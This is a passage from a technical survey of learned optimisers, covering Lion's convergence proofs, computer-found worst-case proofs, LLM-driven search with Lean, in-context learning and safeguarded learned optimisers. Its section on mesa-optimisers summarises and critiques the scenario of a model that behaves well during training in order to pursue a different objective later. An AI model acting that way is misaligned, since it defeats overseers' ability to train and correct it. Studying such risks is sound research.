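The continuous argument leaves out the size of Lion's steps. With a fixed $\eta$, Lion cannot settle at an interior minimum, because each parameter keeps moving by about $\eta$. Proofs about the actual rule therefore use a smaller learning rate for longer runs. The table lists results from *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (Dong, Li and Lin, 2024) and *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (Jiang and Zhang, 2025) for a model with $d$ parameters trained for $T$ steps.

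| Result | Rate | Condition on weight decay | Largest initial parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, parameters limited to $1/\omega$ | $\sqrt d\,T^{-1/4}$ | None | $1/\omega$ |
| Dong and colleagues, no limit | $\sqrt d\,T^{-1/4}$ | $\eta\omega \le 1/(2T)$ | $1/(2\omega)$ |
| Jiang and Zhang, no limit | $\sqrt d\,T^{-1/4}$ | $\eta\omega \le 1/(2T)$ | $\eta$ |
| Jiang and Zhang, modified Lion | $\sqrt d\,T^{-1/3}$ | $\eta\omega \le 1/(2T)$ | $\eta$ |

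The rate bounds the sum of the absolute gradient components, averaged over the run. In the first row, the sum also includes $\omega x_i g_i$ for every parameter, so the total is zero at the resting points just described. At a rate of $T^{-1/4}$, halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. The modified Lion, which corrects its running average using the gradient at the previous point, needs 8 times as many.

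All four results assume that the loss is smooth, so they don't cover ReLU networks. They also assume that gradients are right on average and that their noise has bounded variance. Jiang and Zhang report that Dong and colleagues originally assumed that the loss grows without limit as the parameters do. A later version of that proof drops this assumption.

The condition on weight decay excludes some of the settings in which Lion did best. The vision transformer trained for about 94,000 steps, so $\eta\omega T$ is about 94 at the peak learning rate, above the limit of 0.5, and only the first row of the table can apply. For a language model with 7.5 billion parameters, Chen, Liang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 over about 100,000 steps, which gives an $\eta\omega T$ of 0.1 and meets the condition. Jiang and Zhang's limit on the initial parameters is harder to meet, because weights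 in a layer with 1,024 inputs typically start at around 0.03, about 300 times the learning rate of 0.0001.

Jiang and Zhang also require the weight of the newest gradient in $c_t$ to be at most the square root of its weight in $m_t$. Lion's default momentum settings give weights of 0.1 and 0.01, which just satisfy this. The discovered program's weights of 0.101 and 0.003 do not, since the square root of 0.003 is about 0.055.

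In all these proofs, the weight on the newest gradient also shrinks as runs get longer. Reddi and colleagues' counterexample to Adam shows why this can matter. Its gradient is $C$ on every third step and −1 on the other two, and the best point is −1. With $C = 3$ and default settings, the running average is large enough to keep $c_t$ positive, so Lion moves down at every step and reaches the best point. With $C = 2.2$, the average gradient is only 0.067, so the −1 gradients turn $c_t$ negative. Lion then moves up twice for every step down and ends at +1, the worst point. With less weight on the newest gradient, it would move down at every step. The example does not contradict the theorems, which also assume random noise rather than a fixed cycle.

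### When Lion beats Adam

These rates do not explain why anyone would prefer Lion. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent and the older rule that takes the sign of a single running average also achieve $T^{-1/4}$, and no method of this kind can do better under the same assumptions. In Chen, Liang and colleagues' tests on a vision transformer, two versions of the older sign rule reached 79.5% and 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.1% for AdamW and 80.8% for Lion. Lion's use of separate weights for the update and the running average raised accuracy from below AdamW's to above it.

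Lion's lead also depended heavily on the setting:

- **Data augmentation.** Without strong augmentation, Lion improved the same transformer from 75.5% to 77.4%, a much larger gain.
- **Type of network.** On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it gained only about 0.1 percentage points over AdamW.
- **Batch size.** AdamW did best with 256 images per step and Lion with 4,096. At about 32,000 images per step Lion led by 2.5 points, but Chen, Liang and colleagues expect no advantage below 64.
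- **Language models.** Lion trained models with up to 731 million parameters faster than AdamW did. On models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, its perplexity was no different from that of Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, although its average scores on language tasks were slightly higher.

*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that Lion copes better with rare, extremely large gradients. It assumes only that the noise's absolute value to the power $p$ has a finite average, for some $p$ between 1 and 2, and allows noise to grow with the gradient. The bound for Lion then shrinks as $T^{-(p-1)/(3p-2)}$ over $T$ steps. For $p = 2$ this is again $T^{-1/4}$. For $p = 1.5$ it is $T^{-1/5}$, so halving the bound takes 32 times as many steps.

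The mechanism is plausible, because even an enormous gradient can move a parameter by no more than $\eta$ in one step. However, the proof doesn't establish an advantage over Adam. Yu and colleagues say that no rigorous convergence theory exists for Adam under such noise, so there is no bound to compare with. Moreover, gradient descent with clipping has the same rate in $T$ under the standard version of the assumption.

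Their account also fits the original experiments poorly. They say sign-based rules help most with language models and less in vision, where noise is less extreme, but Chen, Liang and colleagues found some of their clearest gains in vision and none in perplexity on their largest language models. Differences in tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Ranganath (2026) warns in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimisers for language models, that reported gains over AdamW may shrink with fairer tuning or at larger scale.

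### Computing the exact worst case

For simpler update rules, a computer can find both the exact worst case and a proof of it. The technique, performance estimation, goes back to Drori and Teboulle. It applies to methods whose steps are fixed combinations of gradients:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \big(h_{t,0}\,g_0 + h_{t,1}\,g_1 + \dots + h_{t,t}\,g_t\big).$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient at $x_i$, and the designer sets the coefficients $h$ in advance. The aim is to find the function in a given class, such as convex functions with curvature at most $L$, on which the method does worst after $N$ steps.

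The class contains infinitely many functions, but the method uses gradients only at the points it visits. A list of points, loss values and gradients comes from some function in this class exactly when every pair of points satisfies a certain inequality. The unknowns in these inequalities are the loss values and the inner products of the points and gradients. Maximising the final loss over them is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that standard software can solve. The solution is the exact worst case over models of any size.

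One step of gradient descent is enough to show how this produces a proof. Let $L = 1$ and the step size be 1, and put the minimum at $x = 0$ with loss 0. The inequality for two points $x$ and $y$ is

$$f(x) \ge f(y) + \nabla f(y)(x-y) + \tfrac12\big(\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\big)^2 .$$

Apply it with $(x,y)$ equal to $(x_0,x_1)$, $(0,x_0)$ and $(0,x_1)$, multiply each result by ½ and add them up. In terms of the gradients $g_0$ and $g_1$, this gives

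$$f(x_1) \le \tfrac16 x_0^2 - \tfrac38\big(g_0+g_1-\tfrac23x_0\big)^2 - \tfrac18(g_0-g_1)^2 .$$

Squares are never negative, so the loss after one step is at most $x_0^2/6$. A loss that is quadratic near zero and continues with slope ⅓ further out attains this bound exactly, since one step from $x_0 = 1$ moves to ⅔, where the loss is ⅙. The only creative part of the proof was choosing the three weights of ½, and the semidefinite program's dual solution supplies them.

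Researchers have also used the technique to design methods, by choosing the coefficients $h$ that give the best worst-case guarantee. *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization* (Yoon, Suh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this produced the optimized gradient method, whose guarantee is about twice as good as that of Nesterov's accelerated method. Drori later proved that no method can have a better worst case on smooth convex functions.

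This search over optimisers uses a worst-case guarantee as its meta-objective, so the winning method comes with that guarantee. However, the search space is narrow. It excludes Lion, which uses the sign function, and Adam, which divides by a running average. The setting also excludes neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

### Turning computed proofs into readable ones

A computed proof may consist of a large table of weights that changes with the number of steps. A Lyapunov function is easier to understand and works for any number of steps. For gradient descent with $L = 1$ and step size 1, for example,

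$$V_k = k\,f(x_k) + \tfrac12 x_k^2$$

never increases, so $f(x_k) \le x_0^2/(2k)$. At $k = 1$ this bound is three times the exact worst case of $x_0^2/6$, so a correct Lyapunov function need not give the sharpest result.

Earlier software searched for Lyapunov functions of a user-specified form, so it could miss the sharpest bound. Yoon and colleagues start with a sharp computed proof that has explicit formulas for its weights. Their procedure searches for a way to divide the proof's inequalities into layers, one per step, so that the partial sums form a Lyapunov function. This leaves the weights and the bound unchanged. The procedure recovered several Lyapunov proofs that experts had found by hand, some of them years after the original computed proof. It also produced four new ones, including one for gradient descent and one for a new method that is exactly optimal on a class of fixed-point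 problems.

In *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026) automate more of the process with language models. Their system, AutoOPT, first computes the best coefficients numerically. A language model then proposes formulas for these coefficients and drafts a convergence proof, and the proof assistant Lean checks every step. People approve or revise each stage and write up the result.

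One method they found this way reduces the gradient of a smooth convex function. After $N$ steps,

$$\|g_N\|^2 \le L^2R^2\left(\frac{\varpi}{N+1}\right)^4 .$$

Here $g_N$ is the final gradient, $R$ is the distance from the starting point to a minimiser, and $\varpi \approx 2.622$ is the lemniscate constant, which comes from the geometry of a figure-of-eight curve. The dependence on $N$ was already known to be the best possible, but the constant factor in the bound improves on the previous best guarantee by a factor of about 1.35. The second result is a set of formulas for a method previously known only as a list of numbers.

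The improvement of 1.35 is modest, but the division of labour is useful. A language model can propose a wrong formula or a flawed proof without harm, because Lean rejects any proof that doesn't hold. People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

### Searches that rely on test scores

Most searches driven by language models rely on scores rather than a proof checker. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model writes candidate programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. Kim and colleagues credit these systems with new mathematical constructions and improved algorithms.

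The language model replaces random mutation, which changes how the search moves. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models on eight tasks, such as planning routes and fitting equations. The most successful models made frequent small improvements and concentrated their search on an ever smaller region. How often a model beat the best solution so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as how well it solved the task without a search. More novel candidates did not lead to better results on average.

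Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, also saw candidates become more alike over time, and found that the best search procedure varied with the task and the language model. Spending part of the budget on independent first attempts improved the performance of existing systems by 2% to 21%. Neither study searched for neural-network optimisers. If the same tendencies hold for optimisers, these searches will mostly return variations on known rules, which should be easier to analyse than entirely new ones.

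Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, did search for such an optimiser, using random mutation and recombination without a language model. Candidates combined up to four of seven known ingredients, and their score was mostly test accuracy after 500 steps on three small image datasets. The winner was

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\left(0.73\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t) + 3.63\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}\right),$$

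apart from weight decay, with $m_t$ and $v_t$ as in Adam. After 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it scored 0.697 against Adam's 0.647, an improvement of 7.7%. Over all three datasets the improvement was 2.6%.

The result is weak evidence for a better update rule. The search selected rules by test accuracy, and the final comparison used the same datasets, so some of the gain may come from fitting those test sets. The winner's Adam term also has an effective learning rate of 0.0012 × 3.63, over four times Adam's usual 0.001. The winner's learning rate rises at the start of a run and falls later, and Marfinetz does not report giving Adam the same schedule. The winner's running averages are shorter than Adam's, which Marfinetz suggests may suit runs of only 500 steps. If so, the score favours whatever works on short runs with small models, as it did in the search for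 Lion.

### Why Lion could be analysed

Lion is short, and most of its parts were already familiar. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) derives it from sign-based gradient descent by adding momentum and using different weights for the update and the running average. Mathematicians could therefore adapt existing proofs for sign-based rules and for Frank–Wolfe methods. The search was likely to find familiar parts because it started from AdamW. Chen, Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that their program language favours rules similar to popular ones.

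Chen, Liang and colleagues chose Lion over several other algorithms the search found, partly because it was simple, and then removed lines that made no measurable difference. Without this simplification, the theorists would have had to analyse clipped gradients and arcsines. Lion therefore shows that a search can return a rule that people can analyse, but not that searches usually do.

A short update rule can still be hard to prove convergent. Adam is only slightly longer than Lion, yet its original convergence proof failed because its effective step size can grow. Lion avoids this difficulty because its sign function fixes the size of each step before decay. Marfinetz's evolved rule fits on one line and uses only known components, but most of its update is an Adam term, and it has no convergence guarantee.

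## Learning algorithms that form inside trained models

People could read Lion's update rule and simplify it, but a recurrent network or transformer can learn from data without a separate update rule to read. It receives examples of a new task as part of its input, and its predictions improve while its weights stay fixed. Hochreiter and colleagues' LSTM learned quadratic functions this way. Large language models do something similar, called in-context learning, when a prompt contains a few solved examples. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, only the network's hidden states change while it processes the prompt.

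Ordinary training of the weights then serves as meta-training, and reading one sequence of examples is a run of inner training. The search space contains every computation the network could perform under some setting of its weights. Most of these computations are useless as learning algorithms, and nobody can list them. Even so, a short argument is enough to work out what the network will predict if training succeeds completely.

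### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) consider a network that predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. For each sequence, the training procedure resets the network's memory, draws a task $\theta$ at random and generates the symbols from $\theta$. The network never receives $\theta$. Its loss at each step is the negative log of the probability it gave to the next symbol.

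Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability of a whole sequence $\tau$, averaged over all tasks, and let $\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that the network assigns to it. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb E[-\log \pi(\tau)] = \mathbb E[-\log P(\tau)] + \sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)} .$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if $\pi$ equals $P$. The predictor with the lowest loss therefore gives the next symbol the probability

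$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the symbols so far. This is the Bayes-optimal prediction. It averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the data.

Suppose that each task is a coin whose probability of heads, $p$, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The first flip is heads in half of all training sequences, and the first two are both heads in a third of them, since $\int_0^1 p^2\,dp = 1/3$. Two thirds of the sequences that start with heads therefore continue with heads, so the best prediction after one head is 2/3. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the same calculation gives

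$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{k+1}(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp} = \frac{k+1}{n+2} .$$

The network can learn this rule without any instruction in probability theory, because the rule gives the frequencies in the training data.

The optimal predictor also has a guarantee for each task. If there are 1,000 equally likely coins, it gives every sequence at least a thousandth of the probability that the true coin gives it. Its total loss is therefore at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, higher than that of a predictor that knows the coin, however long the sequence is. This guarantee can be established without inspecting the network, because the meta-objective directly rewards the property, but it holds only if meta-training reaches the optimum.

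### What the result assumes and leaves open

Ortega and colleagues assume that some setting of the weights produces the optimal predictor, that there are enough training sequences, and that training finds the minimum. They call the last assumption very strong. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) likewise requires a sufficiently expressive network and full convergence.

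If training stops slightly short of the optimum, the second term in the loss formula measures the remaining error, but only on average over training sequences. If the coins in training have probabilities of heads spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, about one sequence in 340 starts with nine heads in a row, so a terrible prediction after nine heads hardly affects the average loss.

Even perfect training on these coins gives a poor predictor for other coins. The resulting predictor is Bayes-optimal for its training distribution, where no coin's probability of heads exceeds 0.6, so it never predicts a probability above 0.6. On a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, its loss settles at about 0.77 bits per flip, compared with 0.29 for someone who knows the coin's bias.

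The result also doesn't determine how the network computes its predictions. For sequences of ten flips, a network could count heads and flips, which takes 55 different memory states. It could store a separate answer for each of the 1,023 possible histories. Or it could keep only the number of flips and its current prediction $q$, and after each flip $x$ (1 for heads, 0 for tails) apply

$$q \leftarrow q + \frac{x - q}{n+3},$$

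where $n$ is the number of flips before this one. Starting from $q = 1/2$, this reproduces $(k+1)/(n+2)$ exactly. It is also gradient descent on the squared error $(q-x)^2/2$ with a shrinking step size. All three programs have the same loss in training. On an eleventh flip, the lookup table has no entry, while the other two can carry on.

### Comparing trained networks with the optimum

Ortega and colleagues trained a predictor with 20 LSTM cells on 100,000 sequences of ten coin flips. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the picture closely resembled the grid of head and tail counts that the theory suggests. They warn that other training runs may produce different states, because the loss doesn't reward a compact memory.

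Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. In a bandit task, the network repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown rewards, so it has to balance trying both against using the one that looks better. There is a known way to compute the optimal behaviour for all 14 tasks. Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTM networks ten times per task, on episodes of 20 steps.

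The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal ones. Runs that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training but nearly the same by the end. In the examples Mikulik and colleagues plotted, the match also held for 30 steps, longer than any training episode.

To compare the internal computations, Mikulik and colleagues trained one network to translate the LSTM's memory states into those of the optimal program, and another to translate in the opposite direction. A good translation must lead to the same outputs as the original states. Translating from the LSTM to the optimal program worked well, but the reverse translation sometimes gave wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTM stores details it doesn't need. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts, so they lead to one state in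 the optimal program. They may lead to two in the LSTM, and no function can translate one state into both.

A close match between states is weak evidence by itself, because in the bandit tasks even untrained networks had states that translated well into the optimal ones. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that a large random network gives nearly every history its own state, from which a translator can recover the counts. The similarity in outputs is more informative because it depends on how the trained network uses its memory.

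These tasks are simple enough that the optimum is known. For harder tasks, Mikulik and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the optimum or training may fail to find it. They leave open what kind of suboptimal solution would result.

### A gradient step in one attention layer

Researchers can examine the computation more closely in transformers trained on linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ generated by the same hidden weights, followed by a new input $x_{\text{test}}$ whose output the transformer must predict. In an attention layer, every item in the input supplies a key and a value, and the item being updated supplies a query. The layer adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Standard attention computes these weights by applying the softmax function to the products of keys and queries, while linear attention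 uses the products directly.

One step of gradient descent on the squared error of $N$ examples, starting from weights of zero with step size $s$, predicts

$$\hat y = \frac{s}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}}) .$$

This is linear attention with keys $x_i$, values $y_i$ and query $x_{\text{test}}$. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives weights that make a single layer perform this step exactly. The step size is part of the layer's fixed weights.

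A case with one input shows that such a layer predicts correctly only when its learned step size suits the prompt. Let the hidden rule be $y = 2x$ and the learned step size 0.4. From the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the layer predicts $0.2\,(2\cdot1\cdot3 + 4\cdot2\cdot3) = 6$ for $x_{\text{test}} = 3$, which is correct. The correct answer is still 6 if both examples are $(1, 2)$ or both are $(3, 6)$, but the layer predicts 2.4 in the first case and 21.6 in the second. The curvature of the regression loss is the average of $x_i^2$, which is 2.5, 1 and 9 in these three prompts. By the rule for gradient descent on quadratics, the step is therefore right for the first prompt, too short for the second and far too long for the third.

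Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten inputs and ten examples. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent with the best step size. The two also matched on inputs larger than any in training, where both quickly got worse, and when the researchers applied the layer repeatedly with a damping factor. After a simple rescaling, the layer's weights matched the constructed ones. Matching weights are stronger evidence than similar predictions because they show which of the possible computations training found.

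For some models of this kind, the result of training has also been proved. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the optimal transformer in their setting performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix. With one normally distributed input of variance 1, no noise and $N$ examples, the matrix is a single number whose best value is $N/(N+2)$. For ten examples, this gives an average squared error one sixth of that from always predicting zero. The Bayes-optimal predictor makes no error here, since the hidden weight can be computed from one example as $y/x$. A linear attention layer can't perform that division, so training finds the best rule the layer can represent, which is much less accurate than the Bayes-optimal predictor.

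### Deeper networks

Linear transformers with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant they call GD++, which also shrinks the inputs along their most variable directions after each step. This evens out the curvature, so one step size suits all directions better. GD++ reproduced the predictions of a five-layer model almost perfectly with only ten numbers, two per layer. Rescaling no longer made the model's weights agree with the constructed ones, so the evidence for GD++ in this model comes from its behaviour.

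Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer that received inputs and outputs as separate items, as a language model would. Its loss matched that of one gradient step instead of two. Shortly before the loss fell to that level, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring item. They interpret this as the first layer copying items to join each input to its output, after which the second layer performs the gradient step. Training succeeded when the first layer used softmax attention but failed when it used linear attention.

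Other work extends the range of algorithms that transformers can represent. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Bai and colleagues proved that a suitably built transformer can run several gradient steps on many smooth convex losses and choose between learning procedures based on the examples in the prompt. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) covers classification, using a form of gradient descent with a fixed step length. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) argues that deep transformers refine their inference at each layer, and that the fully connected blocks between attention layers allow much more than preconditioned gradient descent. A proof that some weights implement an algorithm doesn't show that training finds them.

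### The number of training tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the training distribution contains a limited number of tasks, $M$. Each task is a list of eight regression weights drawn from a normal distribution, and each prompt contains up to 16 noisy examples.

The predictor with the lowest training loss identifies which of the $M$ training tasks fits the examples. For new tasks drawn from the full normal distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression, which fits the examples directly while pulling the weights slightly towards zero. The two predictors differ greatly when there is a single input and only two training tasks, $y = x$ and $y = -x$. Given five noise-free examples with inputs of 1 or −1 from the new task $y = 0.2x$, and using the experiments'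 noise variance of 0.25, the first predictor estimates a weight of 0.999 because $y = x$ is the closer training task, while ridge regression estimates 0.19.

With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' transformers behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks $M$ increased, they moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences per task made the transformer more specialised below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), but more like ridge regression above it, even though the set of tasks stayed the same.

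At $2^{15}$ tasks, the transformer had seen each one about 3,900 times, and specialising would still have lowered its training loss. The Bayes-optimality result is still correct, but it assumes full convergence, which didn't happen here, and in this case that helps. Training a smaller model for four times as long didn't move its threshold. More weight decay lowered the main model's threshold but also made its performance worse. The cause is therefore some bias in the training process that Raventós and colleagues don't identify. Knowing the task distribution and the meta-objective would not have been enough to predict which of the two algorithms would form.

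The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, from about $2^{14}$ tasks at 8 inputs to $2^{16}$ at 32. This is encouraging for larger problems, because the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks densely grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Raventós and colleagues leave open whether the finding carries over to language, where it is unclear how to divide texts into tasks and count them.

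### The dispute over language models

Researchers disagree about how language models learn from a prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues conjecture that the models use mechanisms similar to gradient descent, but expect their findings to explain only a limited part of the process. *When Context Sticks* summarises the account of Xie and colleagues, who describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference about which hidden concept produced the prompt. Olsson and colleagues emphasise induction heads, attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it.

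These accounts can overlap. The coin predictor above is exactly Bayesian and can also be implemented as gradient descent, so we can't determine from its outputs which description fits its computation. Von Oswald and colleagues regard copying as a second essential mechanism, which prepares the data for the gradient step. The disagreement is therefore partly about which level of description is useful and partly about what the circuits in large models compute.

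The regression experiments are only indirect evidence about the circuits. They use small networks and prompts consisting only of clean input-output pairs, which are rare in ordinary text. Raventós and colleagues also say that more experiments are needed to test whether trained transformers match the proposed constructions. Moreover, networks that agree on typical prompts can still compute different things. One study of linear regression, reported in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, found that prompts designed to mislead one transformer often failed to mislead classical algorithms or transformers trained from other random seeds.

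*When Context Sticks* treats the transformer as a learned optimiser and examines what happens when the examples in a prompt suddenly change distribution. Even a learner that is optimal for its training distribution can predict badly after such a change. After 50 heads followed by 10 tails, the coin predictor still gives heads a probability of 51/62, or 0.82, because no coin changed partway through a training sequence. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* cites experiments in which the data source did change within training sequences, and the networks learned to infer when a new task had begun. Slow adaptation in a language model could therefore come from its training distribution rather than from a faulty learning algorithm.

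### Models with objectives of their own

A learning algorithm can form inside a network even if nobody arranges separate tasks for training. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network with limited memory, trained on one endless stream of data, must keep returning to some memory state. The stretches between these returns act like separate tasks, so training can produce a learning algorithm that nobody intended, and people can't easily control what it learns.

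*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines a more worrying possibility. The paper defines an optimiser as any system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score well on an explicitly represented objective. Training procedures and chess programs that search through moves are both optimisers in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching.

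If training produces a model that runs such a search, Hubinger and colleagues call the model a mesa-optimiser and the objective of its search the mesa-objective. The base objective is the score that training used to select the model. VeLO and Lion receive gradients of a loss that the user chooses, and their whole task is to reduce that loss. A mesa-optimiser, by contrast, may arise when people train a model for some other task, such as navigating mazes, and nobody specifies the objective of its internal search.

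The argument that the two objectives may differ has two parts. The first concerns why training would produce a search at all. Suppose that an environment has $N$ situations, each needing a different strategy. Training can supply a total effort of $P$, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Building a model that does $x$ bits of searching for itself costs $f(x)$ of this effort, and training divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then receives

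$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x .$$

An extra bit of internal search is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than $N$ bits from training, so varied environments, where $N$ is larger, favour search. A general search procedure may also be a shorter program than a long list of special rules. Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model with questionable assumptions, and add that many tasks, such as noughts and crosses, need no search.

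The second part concerns which objective the search would have. Training scores only the model's outputs, and only on the training distribution. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent will navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors. An objective that only correlates with success in training may also be simpler to represent or quicker to evaluate than the intended one, which could make training more likely to find it. In the most extreme case Hubinger and colleagues consider, a capable model with a different objective behaves well during training because doing so helps it pursue that objective later.

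### Criticism and evidence

One objection to the framework is that the base objective scores whole models, whereas the mesa-objective scores the outputs or plans that one model considers, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to agree. This is easy to fix in the maze example, where the base objective is an average of rewards for reaching doors, and both "reach a door" and "reach something red" score the outcome of an episode. But if a model evaluates plans in terms of its own internal representations, comparing the two objectives requires first translating those representations into outcomes, and there is no general method for that.

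The definition of an optimiser is also hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues require an internal search, but admit that no precise and general definition exists and that they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. A coin predictor that computes $(k+1)/(n+2)$ from two counts doesn't seem to search for anything. A predictor that always gives the same answers by taking gradient steps on a squared error looks much more like an optimiser. A maze agent that habitually walks towards red would fail when the doors are blue, and so would one that plans routes to red objects. The danger of learning the wrong goal therefore doesn't depend on a search, although an agent that plans could pursue the wrong goal more effectively in unfamiliar mazes.

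Hubinger and colleagues also argue that when training data can't distinguish between many objectives, most of the mesa-optimisers that score well will have the wrong one. This argument counts the possible solutions, but the outcome depends on which of them training finds. Raventós and colleagues' transformers could have learned a solution that was better in training and worse on new tasks, but they learned it only below the threshold. This supports the claim that training performance doesn't determine behaviour on new tasks, but not the claim that the undesirable solution is generally more likely.

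Von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained transformers as mesa-optimisers, and these are the clearest evidence here that optimisation can form inside a network. The internal objective is the squared error on the examples in the prompt, while training rewards a small error on the new input. These objectives differ because fitting noisy examples too closely makes the next prediction worse. But this is the familiar statistical problem of overfitting, and the regression layer does no planning about the world. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and gave theoretical arguments instead of experiments. Gradient steps in a regression model make it more plausible that training can produce optimisers, as they argued, but are little evidence about what goals a planning system would acquire.

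Hubinger and colleagues suggest building the search into the system by hand and training a separate part to predict the base objective. People would then know where the search happens and which objective it uses. The predicted objective could still be wrong on inputs unlike the training data, just as a predictor trained on nearly fair coins is wrong about a heavily biased one.

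## Guarantees built into the update rule

A very large search space can still guarantee a property if every member has it by construction. Let $N$ be a neural network of any size, and let $\sigma$ be the sigmoid function, whose output lies strictly between 0 and 1. The update rule

$$u(g) = 0.4\,\sigma(N(g))\,g$$

always takes a step between 0 and $0.4\,g$. Like $\tanh(0.4\,g)$, it therefore converges on every one-parameter quadratic with curvature up to 5. This holds whatever the weights of $N$ are, so meta-training can change them freely.

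A similar rule works for models with many parameters. If the loss is $L$-smooth and the network gives parameter $i$ a step size $d_i$ between 0 and $2/L$, the loss falls by at least $\sum_i d_i(1-Ld_i/2)\,g_i^2$ at every step. But such a rule can only rescale the current gradient. It can't use momentum or accept a temporary rise in the loss, and if the network outputs tiny step sizes, the parameters hardly move. Researchers have therefore looked for constructions that give the learned part more freedom.

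### Falling back on a classical step

One option is to let the learned optimiser propose anything and check each proposal. Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, pair a learned optimiser with a classical method. Let $T(x)$ be the point that one classical step reaches from $x$, such as $x - s\nabla f(x)$ for gradient descent. At step $k$ the learned optimiser proposes a point $y$, and the safeguard accepts it if

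$$\|y - T(y)\| \le \alpha\,q_k .$$

Otherwise the next point is $T(x_k)$. The left side is how far the classical method would move from $y$, which for gradient descent is $s$ times the length of the gradient at $y$. The factor $\alpha$ is slightly below 1, and $q_k$ is a reference value computed from the same distance at earlier points. Because $q_k$ lags behind the run, the learned optimiser may get worse for a few steps. Heaton and colleagues allow this because good learned optimisers often don't improve at every step.

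They prove that on convex problems the distance to the set of solutions tends to zero. If the safeguard accepts only finitely many proposals, all later steps are classical, and these converge. If it accepts infinitely many, the reference values fall to zero, so the accepted points approach the solutions. The classical steps in between never increase the distance to a solution. The theorem also requires the classical step to become very long far from the solutions, and a small quadratic penalty on the parameters ensures this. It assumes nothing about the learned optimiser, so the guarantee would hold even if the proposals were random.

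Heaton and colleagues tested this safeguard on sparse signal recovery, which means finding 500 unknowns, most of them zero, from 250 noisy measurements. On problems like those in meta-training, learned methods cut the computation by several orders of magnitude. On signals with twice as many non-zero entries, the learned method failed without the safeguard but converged with it, and the safeguard activated only at iterations 2, 7 and 12. It never activated on another problem, least squares with non-negative unknowns.

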